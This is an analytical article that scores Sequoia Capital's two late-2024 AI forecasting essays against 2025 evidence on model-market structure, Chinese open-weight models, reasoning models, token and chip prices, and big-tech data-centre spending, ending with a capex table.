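# Sequoia Capital's late-2024 AI predictions, scored against 2025

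## The two essays and how their claims are scored

Sequoia Capital is an American venture capital firm. It buys stakes in young private companies and profits if they grow. Don Valentine founded it in 1972, and by January 2025 it managed about $56 billion, according to the Wikipedia article *Sequoia Capital*. In late 2024, three of its partners published two essays on where artificial intelligence was heading.

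Sonya Huang and Pat Grady wrote the first essay, *Generative AI's Act o1* (2024), as part of a series that began in 2022. Machine Learning Times, which reprinted the opening, dates it to 9 October 2024. David Cahn wrote the second, *AI in 2025* (2024). It was online by 11 December 2024, when Entrepreneur India reported its three predictions under his name in *2025 to Test AI Ideas for Viability* (2024). Sequoia Capital's home page has carried both bylines. The October essay's byline reads "by Sonya Huang, Pat Grady, and o1", and o1 is the OpenAI model the essay is named after. Grady now runs the firm with Alfred Lin, according to Colliander's *Sequoia halverar antalet partners* (2026), which cites the Financial Times.

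### What Huang and Grady argued

Huang and Grady started with foundation models, the large general-purpose AI models on which companies build many products. They thought the market for these models had begun to settle, with four groups still able to afford to compete: Microsoft with OpenAI (the maker of ChatGPT), Amazon with Anthropic, Google, and Meta. These groups were competing hard on price. Sellers charge for model use by the token, a unit of text about as long as a word or part of one, and GPT-4's price per token had fallen 98% since OpenAI's previous developer conference.

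With the market settling, Sequoia expected competition to shift to reasoning. A reasoning model, such as o1, is trained to work through a problem at length before answering, whereas an ordinary language model answers immediately from patterns it learned in training. Reasoning therefore takes more inference-time compute, which is the computing power used when a model answers rather than when it is trained.

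Huang and Grady explained the idea through AlphaGo, the program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016. AlphaGo first learned to imitate human experts from roughly 30 million moves. During a match, it simulated many possible continuations, scored them, and chose the move with the best expected result. It played better when it had more time. The difficulty in doing the same with language is scoring the results. A computer can play a game of Go to the end and see who won, or run code and see whether it works, but there is no such check for a draft essay or a travel itinerary. Huang and Grady thought this was why o1 did better at mathematics and coding than at writing. OpenAI had still found that o1 reasoned better with more inference-time compute, so Huang and Grady predicted a move from "massive pre-training clusters" towards "inference clouds", data centres that adjust the computing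 they supply to the difficulty of each task.

The commercial half of the essay concerns the application layer, the companies and products that use foundation models to do particular jobs for customers. Huang and Grady expected start-ups to build these applications, rather than labs such as OpenAI and Google. They pointed out that the labs had produced few breakout products besides ChatGPT. They also thought that good researchers had no desire to learn the details of every trade, so it was "economically rational for them to stop at the API", the interface through which developers pay to use a model. Factory, for example, is a start-up that sells coding agents. An agent is an AI system that uses tools to take a series of actions toward a goal. Factory's product works out how the parts of a program depend on each other, proposes changes, writes tests, brings in a human reviewer, and merges the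 code if the tests pass.

Agents also let companies charge by result. Sierra, a customer-service company, charges for each problem its agent resolves, whereas an ordinary software company charges for each employee who uses the product (a "seat"). Huang and Grady put business spending on services in the trillions of dollars and concluded that AI companies were competing for that money as well as for software budgets.

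### What Cahn argued

Cahn made three predictions for 2025. The first was about a race among five "finalists" that had matched GPT-4 or come close. These were the four groupings in the October essay, plus Elon Musk's xAI. He wrote that they had got there by much the same method and would now rely on different strengths. Google had its own chips and data centres, OpenAI its brand, Anthropic its researchers, and xAI its speed in building data centres. Meta was betting on open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and modify. Cahn expected some of these bets to succeed and others to fail.

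He next predicted that AI search would spread. In AI search, a model reads the sources and writes an answer instead of returning a list of links. Perplexity, an AI search start-up, already had 10 million monthly users. Cahn imagined a separate search product for each profession, so a typical office worker would use one at work and another for everything else.

Cahn's last prediction was that capital expenditure (capex), here mostly what large technology companies spend on data centres and chips, would level off. He had argued in earlier essays that AI revenue fell far short of what would justify this spending, and he expected the shortfall to continue. He reasoned that the large companies had spent heavily in 2024 because they feared losing their cloud businesses to rivals. By the end of the year they controlled most of the data centres and owned large stakes in the model companies, so they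 could stop rushing to secure land and power and finish the projects they had started. Since each company watches the others closely, a pause by some would make it easier for the rest to pause. The new data centres would also lower the price of computing, which would help start-ups because they buy it.

The two essays differ too much to be treated as a single forecast. Huang and Grady described a fight among the model companies that "keeps escalating in a game-theoretic fashion," while Cahn expected the rivalry to calm down. Huang and Grady also foresaw a move away from giant training clusters. Cahn expected the next round of models to need about ten times as much computing, with clusters of 200,000 and then 300,000 chips as the next milestones.

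### Sequoia's stake in the companies it praised

All three authors were writing partly for founders whose companies Sequoia might want to fund (Cahn ended his essay with his email address). Sequoia also owned stakes in many of the companies they praised. Huang and Grady gave six examples of the new agentic companies: Harvey (legal work), Glean (a workplace assistant), Factory, Abridge (medical notes), XBOW (security testing) and Sierra. Sequoia had backed at least five of the six.

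Sequoia's profile page *Pat Grady* dates its partnership with Harvey to 2023, and *Sonya Huang* dates the one with Glean to 2022. Sequoia also led XBOW's first funding round (*Partnering with XBOW*) and invested in Factory (*Partnering with Factory*). In June 2024 Factory reported a further $15 million round, led by Sequoia, at a valuation of $120 million. Sierra launched in February 2024 with $110 million from Sequoia and another firm, Benchmark (Robison, 2024, *Ex-Salesforce co-CEO Bret Taylor and longtime Googler Clay Bavor raised $110 million*). Grady introduced Sierra's co-founder Bret Taylor at a Sequoia event and said Sequoia was "lucky enough to be in business with him". Grady's page also lists Day.ai, with the date 2023. Day.ai is a start-up whose customer database Huang and Grady called "a glimpse of the future". Abridge appears on neither partner's page.

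Some of Cahn's examples are also Sequoia investments. Of his five finalists, Sequoia had held stakes in OpenAI since 2021 and xAI since 2024, according to its pages on the two companies. The OpenAI page lists Grady and Huang among the partners responsible. Sequoia did not invest in Anthropic until 2026. Three of the companies Cahn named as search tools for professionals (Harvey, Glean and the medical start-up OpenEvidence) are also on the two partners' lists, though Perplexity is not.

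Sequoia's financial interest in its predictions does not make them false, and as an investor in private companies it sees figures that outsiders do not. But that interest is stronger for some predictions than for others. Sequoia's start-ups gain directly if the labs leave applications alone and customers start paying for finished work, and cheaper computing lowers their costs. The examples therefore deserve more suspicion than the general arguments. On foundation models, the partners' advice did not match the firm's own investment. Three years after Sequoia bought into OpenAI, Huang and Grady warned that financial investors in model companies suffered from a "wowed by science" bias.

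### The eleven claims

The essays contain eleven claims that evidence from 2025 can bear on. Huang and Grady made these six:

1. The model market settles around a few well-funded alliances.
2. Tokens get cheaper and more plentiful.
3. Reasoning at inference time becomes the main race, and "inference clouds" replace giant training clusters.
4. The labs mostly stop at selling access to their models and leave applications to others.
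5. Agentic applications quickly become more capable, and systems of several agents working together may spread.
6. AI companies sell finished work, priced by outcome, and not software priced by seat.

Cahn made the other five:

7. The five finalists diverge, and their order is contested.
8. AI search spreads.
9. Returns on AI spending stay problematic.
10. Capex begins to stabilise.
11. Compute prices keep falling.

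A few other statements about the future can't be checked. Huang and Grady suspected that AI would produce about twenty application companies with more than $1 billion in revenue, as the cloud and mobile eras each had, but they set no date. They also moved from "no" to "no longer so sure" on whether AI would destroy established software companies, a position that no outcome could contradict.

### How a vague sentence becomes a test

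Each claim receives one of four verdicts (right, partly right, wrong or untestable), based only on evidence up to 31 December 2025. This cutoff is a little unfair to Huang and Grady, because they wrote about AI's "next act" and a claim of theirs that failed in 2025 could still come true later. Only Cahn tied his predictions to 2025. A claim is "partly right" if only one of its two halves held, or if it predicted a trend that moved in the right direction but not far enough. It is "untestable" if no plausible outcome could have contradicted it.

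Neither essay gives probabilities, so nobody can check whether the authors' confidence was justified. Many of the claims are also hedged. For example, the claim that multi-agent systems "may begin to proliferate" can't be wrong if taken literally. In the verdicts, "may" and "should" count as "more likely than not". This is stricter than the authors' wording, but without it several of the claims could not fail.

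Some claims were also largely true when published. GPT-4's price had already fallen 98% when Huang and Grady predicted cheaper tokens. That December another investor, Garg (2024), wrote in *Ten predictions for tech and AI in 2025* that the cost of machine intelligence had fallen a thousandfold in three years, from $60 per million tokens for GPT-3 to $0.06 for Meta's Llama 3.2. Anyone who assumed the trend would continue would have made the same prediction. Sierra was already charging by outcome, and the claim about alliances described the market at the time. Getting any of these right deserves less credit than correctly predicting that a trend was about to change.

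Cahn's claim about capex is of that harder kind, and scoring it takes a lot of interpretation. Under the heading "CapEx will begin to stabilize in 2025", he called 2025 "a stabilization year for AI CapEx", but a paragraph later he wrote more cautiously that "we may see some normalization". "Stabilize" could mean that spending stops rising or that it rises more slowly, and one quiet quarter might be enough to meet the condition "begin to".

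His details help. Working from figures for the third quarter of 2024, he named four companies. He thought spending at Microsoft and Google was already starting to level off, and that Amazon and Meta, which were still increasing theirs, might reach a steady state in early 2025. A fair test therefore takes the combined capex of those four companies and compares calendar 2025 with calendar 2024:

- If the total rose by 10% or less, the claim is right.
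- If it rose by more than 10%, but at less than half the rate of growth in 2024, the claim is partly right.
- If it grew faster than that, the claim is wrong.

The 10% figure is a judgement, and someone else might choose 15%. Choosing it before looking at the result matters more than the exact number. A slowdown that started only in the last months of 2025 would fail this test, which seems reasonable because Cahn expected the steady state early in the year.

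### Investors who graded themselves

Other investors have published grades for their own 2025 predictions, which show how easily graders relax their standards once they know the results. In *Scoring 2025's Predictions*, the venture capitalist Tomasz Tunguz (2025) marked each of his ten predictions between 0 and 1, for a total of 7.85. Some of his marks are strict. He had predicted that venture investment in the United States would hold at $210–230 billion and that the money raised by venture funds would grow by 20%. Investment came to about $220 billion, but fundraising was heading for a fall of about 20%, so he gave himself half a mark.

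He scored some other predictions more generously. He had predicted that the volume of payments in stablecoins, digital tokens that track an ordinary currency, would be more than three times Visa's. He gave himself full marks, though he reported only "nearly 3x". He had also predicted that the largest cloud companies would spend more than $125 billion on data centres. He put the actual figure at $315–350 billion, so the prediction was correct, but the threshold was so low that passing it is little evidence of foresight.

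In *Where AI is headed in 2026* (2025), Ashu Garg of the venture firm Foundation Capital graded his own predictions without numerical scores. He combined two of his original ten, then counted five as right, three as early and one as wrong. A year earlier he had written that Nvidia's near-monopoly on AI chips "will end", but he graded a milder claim, that it "would face real challenges", and counted it as right. His "early" group is also doubtful, because it includes the prediction that the simple chat box would feel as dated as the command line by the end of 2025. A prediction that has not come true by its deadline is wrong, and the verdicts on Cahn's claims follow that rule. A third firm, Madrona, gave itself 3.5 out of 5 in a piece titled *2026*.

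Cahn did not publish grades for his predictions. A year later, in *AI in 2026* (2025), he made new predictions without returning to the old ones, though he observed that demand for capex from the large technology companies was "stronger than ever".

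## The model market and the rise of Chinese open-weight models

Claims 1 and 7 both concern the companies that train foundation models. Huang and Grady thought the market had settled around a few alliances, and Cahn thought the leading companies would become less alike during 2025 and compete for rank. The cost of training a frontier model is an argument for both claims. It is so high, Huang and Grady wrote, that only companies with "access to vast sums of capital remain in play". Cloud companies can supply that capital on unusually good terms, because a lab that takes money from Microsoft or Amazon returns much of it as revenue by renting their computers. Cahn could also point to Inflection, Adept and Character, which had dropped out in 2024.

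### The five finalists in 2025

Cahn's five finalists were Huang and Grady's four groups plus xAI. The table lists the strength he expected each to rely on and its main models of 2025.

| Finalist | Expected strength | Main models of 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Google | Vertical integration (its own chips, data centres and models) | Gemini 2.5 Pro (June), Gemini 3 Pro (November) |
| OpenAI | Brand | o3 (April), GPT-5 (August), GPT-5.2 (December) |
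| Anthropic | Talent | Claude 3.7 Sonnet (February), Claude Opus 4 (May), Claude Opus 4.5 (November) |
| xAI | Data-centre construction | Grok 3 (February), Grok 4 (July) |
| Meta | Open-weight models | Llama 4 Scout and Maverick (April) |

The research group Epoch AI combines many benchmark results into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. The November 2024 version of OpenAI's GPT-4o scored 129 on it. A year later, GPT-5.2 scored 153.7, Gemini 3 Pro 153.5, Claude Opus 4.5 149.9 and Grok 4 147.4. The margins of error are several points, so the first two are effectively tied. Google passed GPT-5 with Gemini 3 Pro on 18 November, and OpenAI caught up 23 days later with GPT-5.2.

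That was a recovery for Google, whose Gemini 2.5 Pro had scored slightly below o3 in June. Even so, Gemini 2.5 Pro had kept many of its early users on OpenRouter, a service through which developers send requests to models from many companies. *State of AI* (Aubakirova, Atallah and colleagues, 2025) found that about 40% of the people who began using the model there in June 2025 were still active in the fifth month. Claude Sonnet 4's first users stayed at a similar rate. People who started using either model after them left much faster.

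OpenAI kept the largest revenue of the specialist labs. Cahn had cited reports of more than $3.6 billion for 2024, and he thought brand explained it, since surveys showed that far more people could name ChatGPT unprompted than Claude or Gemini. OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, later put annualised revenue above $20 billion for 2025, against $6 billion for 2024. (Annualised revenue multiplies a recent month's sales by twelve, so for a growing company it exceeds what the year actually brought in.)

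Anthropic was smaller and grew faster. By its own account, annualised revenue rose from about $1 billion at the start of 2025 to more than $5 billion in August, much of it from programming. Customers were willing to pay extra for its models. Aubakirova and colleagues found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Sonnet 4 cost OpenRouter's users about $2 per million tokens, while Gemini 2.0 Flash and one version of DeepSeek V3 cost less than $0.40, yet all four were used about as much. It is hard to tell from outside whether Anthropic owed this to its researchers, as Cahn's label implies.

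xAI's strength did less for it than Cahn thought it might. He had written that xAI was well placed if scale turned out to be all that mattered, and xAI certainly tried scale. Epoch AI estimates, with low confidence, that training Grok 4 took about 5 × 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, more than seven times as many as GPT-5. Grok 4 scored level with o3 in July, and GPT-5 scored higher four weeks later.

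Meta had the worst year of the five. VentureBeat described the two Llama 4 models it released in April as "severely lacking". A third, the two-trillion-parameter Behemoth, still had no release date in March 2026. *The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026) found that in January 2025 Meta had 37.4% of the tokens processed by OpenRouter's ten most-used open-weight models. By August, no Llama model was in the top ten. Meta changed course about a year after Cahn wrote that the "posture of each of the players has solidified". *Cursor, Kimi & the Open Source Imperative* (Tunguz, 2026) cites a December 2025 Bloomberg report on Meta's turn to closed development, and in April 2026 Meta released Muse Spark without publishing the weights.

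The alliances between labs and cloud companies survived 2025, but they stopped being exclusive. In January Microsoft gave up being OpenAI's only cloud supplier but kept a right of first refusal on new capacity. It gave up that right in October, in a restructuring that left it with about 27% of OpenAI. Within a week, OpenAI had signed a $38 billion cloud contract with Amazon. Anthropic, Amazon's partner, agreed in October to use up to a million of Google's chips. In November Microsoft and Nvidia agreed to invest up to a combined $15 billion in Anthropic, which committed to buying $30 billion of computing from Microsoft. These deals fit the argument about capital well, since the labs had outgrown what a single backer could supply, but they fit poorly with the claim that the "market structure itself is solidifying."

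By late 2026 three of the five were clearly ahead. Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief* that Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra were tied for first on Epoch's index in October, and that Google was closer to the top than at any time since February. Meta had come close to the leaders again in the spring, when its Muse Spark scored 155.1 against 156.1 for GPT-5.4, also from OpenAI.

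### The developers neither essay named

Neither essay mentions a Chinese company. The three that matter most here are DeepSeek, a Hangzhou lab that grew out of a hedge fund; Alibaba, the e-commerce and cloud group, which makes the Qwen models; and Moonshot AI, a start-up that makes the Kimi models. Moonshot's backers include Alibaba, Tencent and HongShan, which VentureBeat identifies as the former Sequoia China.

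Alibaba released Qwen 2.5 in September 2024, before either essay appeared. DeepSeek released V3 in late December, about two weeks after Cahn's essay. SemiAnalysis gave V3 a score of 94.1 on a composite of benchmarks, against 95.5 for GPT-4o. Cahn had defined a finalist as a company that had matched GPT-4 "or got close enough", so DeepSeek met his test before 2025 began.

In January 2025 DeepSeek followed V3 with R1, a reasoning model, and the pair caused alarm in Silicon Valley because they came close to the best American models at a fraction of the cost. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measured how long after the first publicly available closed model each open-weight release reached the same score. R1 was 130 days behind, whereas Meta's Llama 3.1 405B had been only 71 days behind at its release in July 2024. But the best open-weight models now came from Chinese companies,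 and more of them were coming out. Alibaba released Qwen3 in April 2025, the same month as Llama 4, and Moonshot released Kimi K2 in July amid a run of strong Chinese models.

### Counting downloads

Lambert and Brand provide the most detailed count of how widely these models were adopted. They track about 1,500 language models released since ChatGPT, excluding image generators and other specialised systems, and assign each to the country where its developer is headquartered. Their main measure is downloads from Hugging Face, the website where most developers publish open-weight models. Hugging Face gave them monthly figures for the largest developers up to July 2025, and they removed unexplained spikes from that data. Since then they have collected the totals themselves every day.

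In March 2025 American models had 177 million cumulative downloads and Chinese models had 97 million. The Chinese total passed the American one in late July, and Qwen overtook Llama in September. By March 2026 Chinese models had 1.15 billion downloads, American models 723 million, and European models 163 million. Developers adapt open-weight models by training them further on their own data, and Chinese models' share of new adaptations rose from 10% in November 2023 to 70% in February 2026.

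A "download" is any request for a model's files, so an automated test that fetches a model every night adds more downloads than a company that fetches it once and serves it to a million customers. This inflates the counts for small models most. Models with fewer than 10 billion parameters account for about three quarters of downloads, and they don't compete with GPT-5. The Chinese lead also comes almost entirely from Alibaba, whose Qwen models had 942 million of the 1.15 billion Chinese downloads. All the other Chinese developers together had roughly 208 million, well below the American total. DeepSeek is strongest among the largest models, where it has 47% of downloads.

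### Counting tokens

Traffic on OpenRouter is a closer measure of actual use. Aubakirova and colleagues, who work at OpenRouter and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, studied more than 100 trillion tokens, with most of their analysis covering November 2024 to November 2025. They used records such as which model a customer chose and how many tokens it processed, but did not see prompts or answers. Chinese open-weight models' share of weekly tokens was as low as 1.2% in late 2024 and reached nearly 30% in some weeks of 2025. Their share averaged 13% over the year, compared with 13.7% for open-weight models from elsewhere and about 70% for closed models from outside China.

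Lambert and Brand give a much higher figure for the same platform: Chinese models went from 2.8% of tokens to over 70% in fourteen months. The two results are compatible because they have different denominators. Lambert and Brand used data on only the ten most popular open-weight models each month, which excludes closed models. Open-weight models carried about a third of OpenRouter's tokens in late 2025. If Chinese developers had 70% of that third, they had about 23% of all tokens, consistent with a share that approached 30% in its best weeks.

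Both percentages cover only OpenRouter traffic, although Tunguz presents the rise from 1.2% to nearly 30% as a share of "global AI usage". OpenRouter attracts developers who like to switch between models. Its data excludes people chatting in ChatGPT, companies that buy directly from OpenAI or Anthropic, and anyone running a downloaded model on their own machines. Some of those downloaded models are probably Chinese. The mix of work is also unusual, with role-play and storytelling making up more than half of open-weight use.

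*Who Uses Open-Weight Models?* (Dunivin, 2026) searched 21 million scientific articles and found about 157,000 that used a language model in their research. Among papers that relied on a single model family, the share using OpenAI's GPT models fell from 80.9% in 2023 to 44.2% in the first half of 2026, while Qwen's share reached 22%. After adjusting for other differences between papers, the study estimated that 37.1% of those with authors at Chinese institutions used a Chinese open-weight model, compared with 9.2% of those with no visible link to China. At least in science, part of the worldwide rise of Chinese models therefore comes from researchers at Chinese institutions.

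### Was the omission foreseeable?

Adoption figures in late 2024 showed Llama at its peak. Meta's share of new adaptations had reached 44% that August, and its lead in downloads was still growing. Chinese models had very little usage on OpenRouter. An investor who looked at what American start-ups were building on would have seen Llama, and it would be unreasonable to expect either essay to have predicted that Chinese models would overtake it within a year.

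Leaving out Chinese developers altogether is harder to excuse. Qwen 2.5, which Lambert and Brand identify as the pivotal release in Qwen's rise, was already out. Cahn also meant his list to be complete, since he named the companies that had dropped out as well as those still competing. Meta was the only open-model developer he discussed, and he thought it would do well if frontier progress slowed and its free models could catch up. Releasing free models was a reasonable strategy, but it worked for Alibaba instead. The essays most likely treated the American market as the whole market, though neither says so.

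### What the American labs kept

Huang and Grady's original claim was about who could compete at the frontier, and on that they were right. Since 2023 every model at the top of Epoch AI's index has come from the United States, with Chinese models seven months behind on average. Epoch AI put the best open-weight models about three months behind the best closed ones in October 2025 and four months behind in May 2026, its latest overall estimate. Its *Open-weight models* put the lag in cybersecurity at six to seven months in October 2026. Raschka, using a different index, put the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, 93 days behind on 3 December 2026, and the best American open-weight model 177 days behind.

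Most of the money also went to closed models. They handled about 70% of OpenRouter's tokens and generally cost more per token, so their share of spending there must have been higher than 70%. Aubakirova and colleagues conclude that people use closed models for valuable tasks and open ones for high-volume, cheaper work. Alibaba, which accounts for most downloads of Chinese models, is the kind of rich cloud company that Huang and Grady said would survive.

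DeepSeek and Moonshot fit that defence less well. Epoch AI estimates that DeepSeek-V3.2 and Kimi K2 Thinking, both from late 2025, each took about 4.2 × 10²⁴ operations to train, a fifth of its estimate for the original GPT-4 and about a sixteenth of its estimate for GPT-5. Both models scored around 146, some 20 points above GPT-4 and just below OpenAI's o3, released that April. Being first still cost enormous sums, but a company could follow several months later for much less, and by the end of 2025 a large group of developers found that good enough. Huang and Grady's argument did not account for companies that followed in this way.

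### Building on Chinese models

The consequences for American start-ups, Sequoia's own territory, became clear in 2026. In March Cursor, a coding company valued at $29.3 billion, launched a model called Composer 2 without saying where it came from. Within hours a developer intercepted the product's traffic and found an identifier that pointed to Moonshot's Kimi K2.5. Cursor confirmed that it had built Composer 2 on Kimi and admitted that it should have said so. *A technical report on Composer 2* (Rush) explains that Cursor first trained Kimi further on a mix of data that emphasised code. It then used reinforcement learning, in which the model practises tasks and learns from the results, in realistic Cursor sessions. According to VentureBeat, Lee Robinson, a vice-president at Cursor, said that about a quarter of the total computing had gone into the Kimi base and the rest into Cursor's own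 training. Moonshot was pleased, and said in a statement reproduced by Willison (2026) that Cursor had access through an authorised commercial partnership.

In Sequoia Capital's *America's Open-Model Paradox* (July 2026), Dean Meyer and Konstantine Buhler wrote that most American AI start-ups "seem to be using Chinese open weights somewhere in their stack", but they cited no survey. Their main concern is distillation, the training of one model on the outputs of another. OpenAI and Anthropic forbid companies to train competing models this way, but Moonshot's licence does not. Thinking Machines, an American lab, therefore used data from Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 in the early post-training of its Inkling model. Meyer and Buhler also suspect that Chinese labs distil American models without permission, which would help to explain how they follow American labs so cheaply.

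They accept that a start-up can keep any model it has already downloaded, so if Chinese labs stopped publishing new ones, its products would keep working but gradually fall behind. They propose that American labs sell limited rights to train on their models, which would suit the start-ups that Sequoia funds. Less than two years earlier, Sequoia's map of the model market had included no Chinese companies.

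### Verdicts on claims 1 and 7

Claim 1 is partly right. Well-funded American groups had the leading models throughout 2025, as Huang and Grady expected. But the market's structure kept changing. The cloud partnerships became less exclusive, Meta fell out of the leading group, and Chinese developers became the main suppliers of open-weight models before the end of the year.

Claim 7 is right. The finalists diverged, and OpenAI and Google were still competing for first place in December. The prediction was fairly safe, because Cahn didn't say who would win, and five rivals with different strategies were unlikely to end the year even. The list of finalists held up worst, because by New Year's Day at least one more company belonged on it.

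## Reasoning models, computing costs and data-centre spending

Most of the leading models released in 2025, both American and Chinese, were reasoning models, as Huang and Grady had predicted. The two thought o1 let a language model do better by taking longer on each problem, as search had done for AlphaGo.

OpenAI kept o1's design secret, but the broad method was reinforcement learning on chains of thought. A chain of thought is the working that a model writes out before its answer. During training, the model attempts a problem many times, a grader checks the answers, and the training process makes the kinds of working that led to correct answers more likely. Huang and Grady noted that o1 had learned to backtrack when it got stuck. Longer reasoning uses more inference-time compute, the computing power used to produce an answer. OpenAI plotted accuracy against the logarithm of computing power,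 so each equal step up in accuracy multiplied the computing power required.

Huang and Grady called this a new scaling law, alongside the older one that models improve with more data and computing in training. Besides the difficulty of scoring open-ended work, another limit they saw was that thinking for longer doesn't help anyone recall a fact, such as the capital of Bhutan. They took that example from the OpenAI researcher Noam Brown.

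### R1 and the Olympiad

DeepSeek published a version of the method in January 2025, when it released R1 with a paper on the model's training. It made an experimental version, R1-Zero, by applying reinforcement learning with simple grading to its V3 base model. A mathematics answer had to match the known result, and code had to pass its tests. During training, R1-Zero's score on AIME, an American school mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 71.0%. Its answers also grew much longer, although nobody had programmed it to write more. R1 was also trained on written examples, which made its reasoning easier to read.

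DeepSeek had also tried and abandoned a search like AlphaGo's. Text allows far more continuations than a board game, and the researchers could not train a model to score half-finished reasoning reliably. Huang and Grady were therefore right that scoring was the hard part. DeepSeek avoided this problem by scoring only the finished answer, so the AlphaGo analogy was more accurate about the result than about how DeepSeek achieved it.

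By the summer OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and xAI all sold reasoning models. Among Cahn's finalists, only Meta did not, and its Llama 4 models answered immediately. In July experimental models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind each scored 35 points out of 42 at the International Mathematical Olympiad, enough for a gold medal. They solved five of the six problems within the contest's time limits and wrote their proofs in ordinary language. Proofs are harder to grade than numerical answers, so the result suggested that the method could work somewhat beyond problems whose answers are easiest to check.

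Aubakirova and colleagues found that reasoning models' share of tokens on OpenRouter rose from negligible in early 2025 to more than half by late in the year. Some of that rise reflects customers simply upgrading to new flagship models, most of which were reasoning models. The figure counts every token that passes through a reasoning model, including the customer's own prompt.

### The Riemann hypothesis

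Huang and Grady wondered what would happen once a model could think for days or decades, and asked, "Will we solve the Riemann Hypothesis?" The hypothesis, which dates from 1859, concerns where a particular function equals zero, which helps mathematicians estimate how often prime numbers occur. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, proved it with the company's Claude model and released the proof on 20 November 2026.

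The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step of an argument. Volunteers reported in the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) that dozens of people had compiled the code. Two independent tools confirmed that it proved the right statement, and several separately written checkers accepted the proof. The timing surprised experts. According to Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, the mathematician Terence Tao had recently speculated that an AI-assisted proof might come in 2050.

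Huang and Grady's argument should work on this sort of problem, since Lean can confirm a proof as clearly as the end of a game of Go shows who won. But Alpöge's work involved months of repeated exchanges with Claude under expert guidance, rather than a model left alone to think, according to a Quanta Magazine account summarised in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026). Williams also suggests that this kind of ability may not reach far beyond mathematics and code, so models could solve the hardest problems and still struggle to plan a wedding. Huang and Grady had made nearly the same point about travel itineraries.

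### Training clusters and "inference clouds"

If computing had moved from training clusters to "inference clouds", labs would have spent a growing share of it on inference, or running models for customers, and training would have needed less. Inference's share did grow. According to press reports that Epoch AI collected, OpenAI spent $3 billion on training in 2024, $1.8 billion on inference and a further $1 billion on research computing spread over several years, so inference was less than a third of the total. For 2025, Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users Explorer* puts OpenAI's split between research and inference at roughly even, while Epoch AI's *Can AI companies become profitable* uses 40% for inference. Anthropic's proportion was similar, with $4.1 billion spent on training models in 2025 and about $2.7 billion on running them, according to Epoch AI's reading of figures in The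 Information.

Training did not shrink, however. OpenAI's research and training budget for computing grew from about $5 billion in 2024 to a projected $9 billion in 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5*. GPT-5's final training run was smaller than GPT-4.5's, but Epoch AI thought the total computing behind GPT-5, including experiments, was probably larger. It also expected OpenAI to return to bigger runs. Reasoning models add to the demand for training because reinforcement learning requires them to work through enormous numbers of practice problems. In March 2026, S&P Global (2026) still described training as the main use of AI data centres and expected inference to overtake it by the end of the decade.

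One part of the inference-cloud idea, matching the amount of computing to the task, did happen in 2025. When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August, ChatGPT began sending easy questions to a fast model and hard ones to a slower reasoning model.

### Cheaper tokens and larger bills

Epoch AI has measured how quickly the price of a fixed level of AI performance falls. The original GPT-4 cost $37.50 per million tokens in March 2023. By December 2024, Microsoft's small Phi 4 model cost $0.12 per million tokens and comfortably beat GPT-4's score on a set of PhD-level science questions. Epoch AI estimates that the price of matching that GPT-4 score fell 40-fold a year across the whole period. The rate ranged from 9-fold to 900-fold a year for other tests and scores, and Epoch AI warned that the fastest declines were recent and might not last. Its data stop in early 2025.

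Du (2026), in *Tiered Super-Moore's Law*, tracked prices into 2026 and found a much slower decline. The price of economy models halved every 1.10 years and that of mid-tier models every 1.55 years, equivalent to falls of about 47% and 36% a year. Epoch AI's rate applies to customers who never need more than GPT-4's abilities, whereas Du's applies to those who keep buying from the same tier as its models improve. Most customers probably behave more like the second group, for whom prices have fallen far more slowly.

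Customers can also spend more while paying less per token. In Aubakirova and colleagues' data, the average OpenRouter request, counting both prompt and answer, grew from about 1,650 tokens in early 2024 to about 6,400 in late 2025. If the price per token had halved over that time, the average request would still have cost almost twice as much. Longer prompts account for most of the increase, but answers nearly tripled in length, mostly because of reasoning. Customers also move to better models. Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025) point out in *The Price of Progress* that much of the progress on benchmarks came from models that cost more to run.

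The number of requests is rising as well. In June 2026 Mantell and Stewart reported estimates that global capacity to produce tokens was growing three- to fourfold a year, while demand was growing about tenfold. Tokens had become more plentiful, as Huang and Grady expected, but supply still fell short of demand.

### The price of renting chips

Cahn's prediction about computing prices concerned the chips themselves, which start-ups usually rent by the hour. It assumed that the large technology companies would build more capacity than they needed.

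Computing prices fell in 2025, most clearly in June, when Amazon cut its prices for machines with Nvidia's H100 and A100 chips by up to 45%. Newer chips also do more work for the money. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) puts the historical improvement at about 30% a year.

The trend then reversed, and by May 2026 the price of an hour on an AI chip had risen about 30% since the start of the year, even though the world's stock of AI computing had roughly tripled in 2025. Epoch AI thought the most likely cause was the growth of Anthropic and OpenAI. Cahn was right about the direction of prices in 2025, but the glut that was expected to keep pushing them down had not appeared.

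### The capex forecast

Cahn's case for a pause in capital spending looked sensible in December 2024. That spending had already roughly doubled since before ChatGPT, and the companies had signed their deals for land and power.

Microsoft did hesitate in late 2024. According to *Follow the CAPEX 2025 Retrospective*, Platformonomics' tenth annual review of this spending, the company slowed construction, abandoned gigawatts of leased capacity and told investors that capex growth would slow. It reversed that guidance a quarter later.

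In 2025 the four companies Cahn had named spent $416 billion on capex, up 66% from $251 billion. The table shows each company's 2025 capex and growth, from Platformonomics, and the upper end of its 2026 spending plans, from Bloomberg's *US Big Tech ratchets up AI spending to $725b this year* (2026).

| Company | Growth in 2024 | Growth in 2025 | Capex in 2025 | Plan for 2026, as of May |
|---|---|---|---|---|
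| Amazon | about 100% (cloud business only) | 61% | $134.7 billion | $200 billion |
| Microsoft | 83% | 56% | $118.0 billion | $190 billion |
| Google | 63% | 74% | $91.5 billion | $190 billion |
| Meta | 40% | 84% | $72.2 billion | $145 billion |

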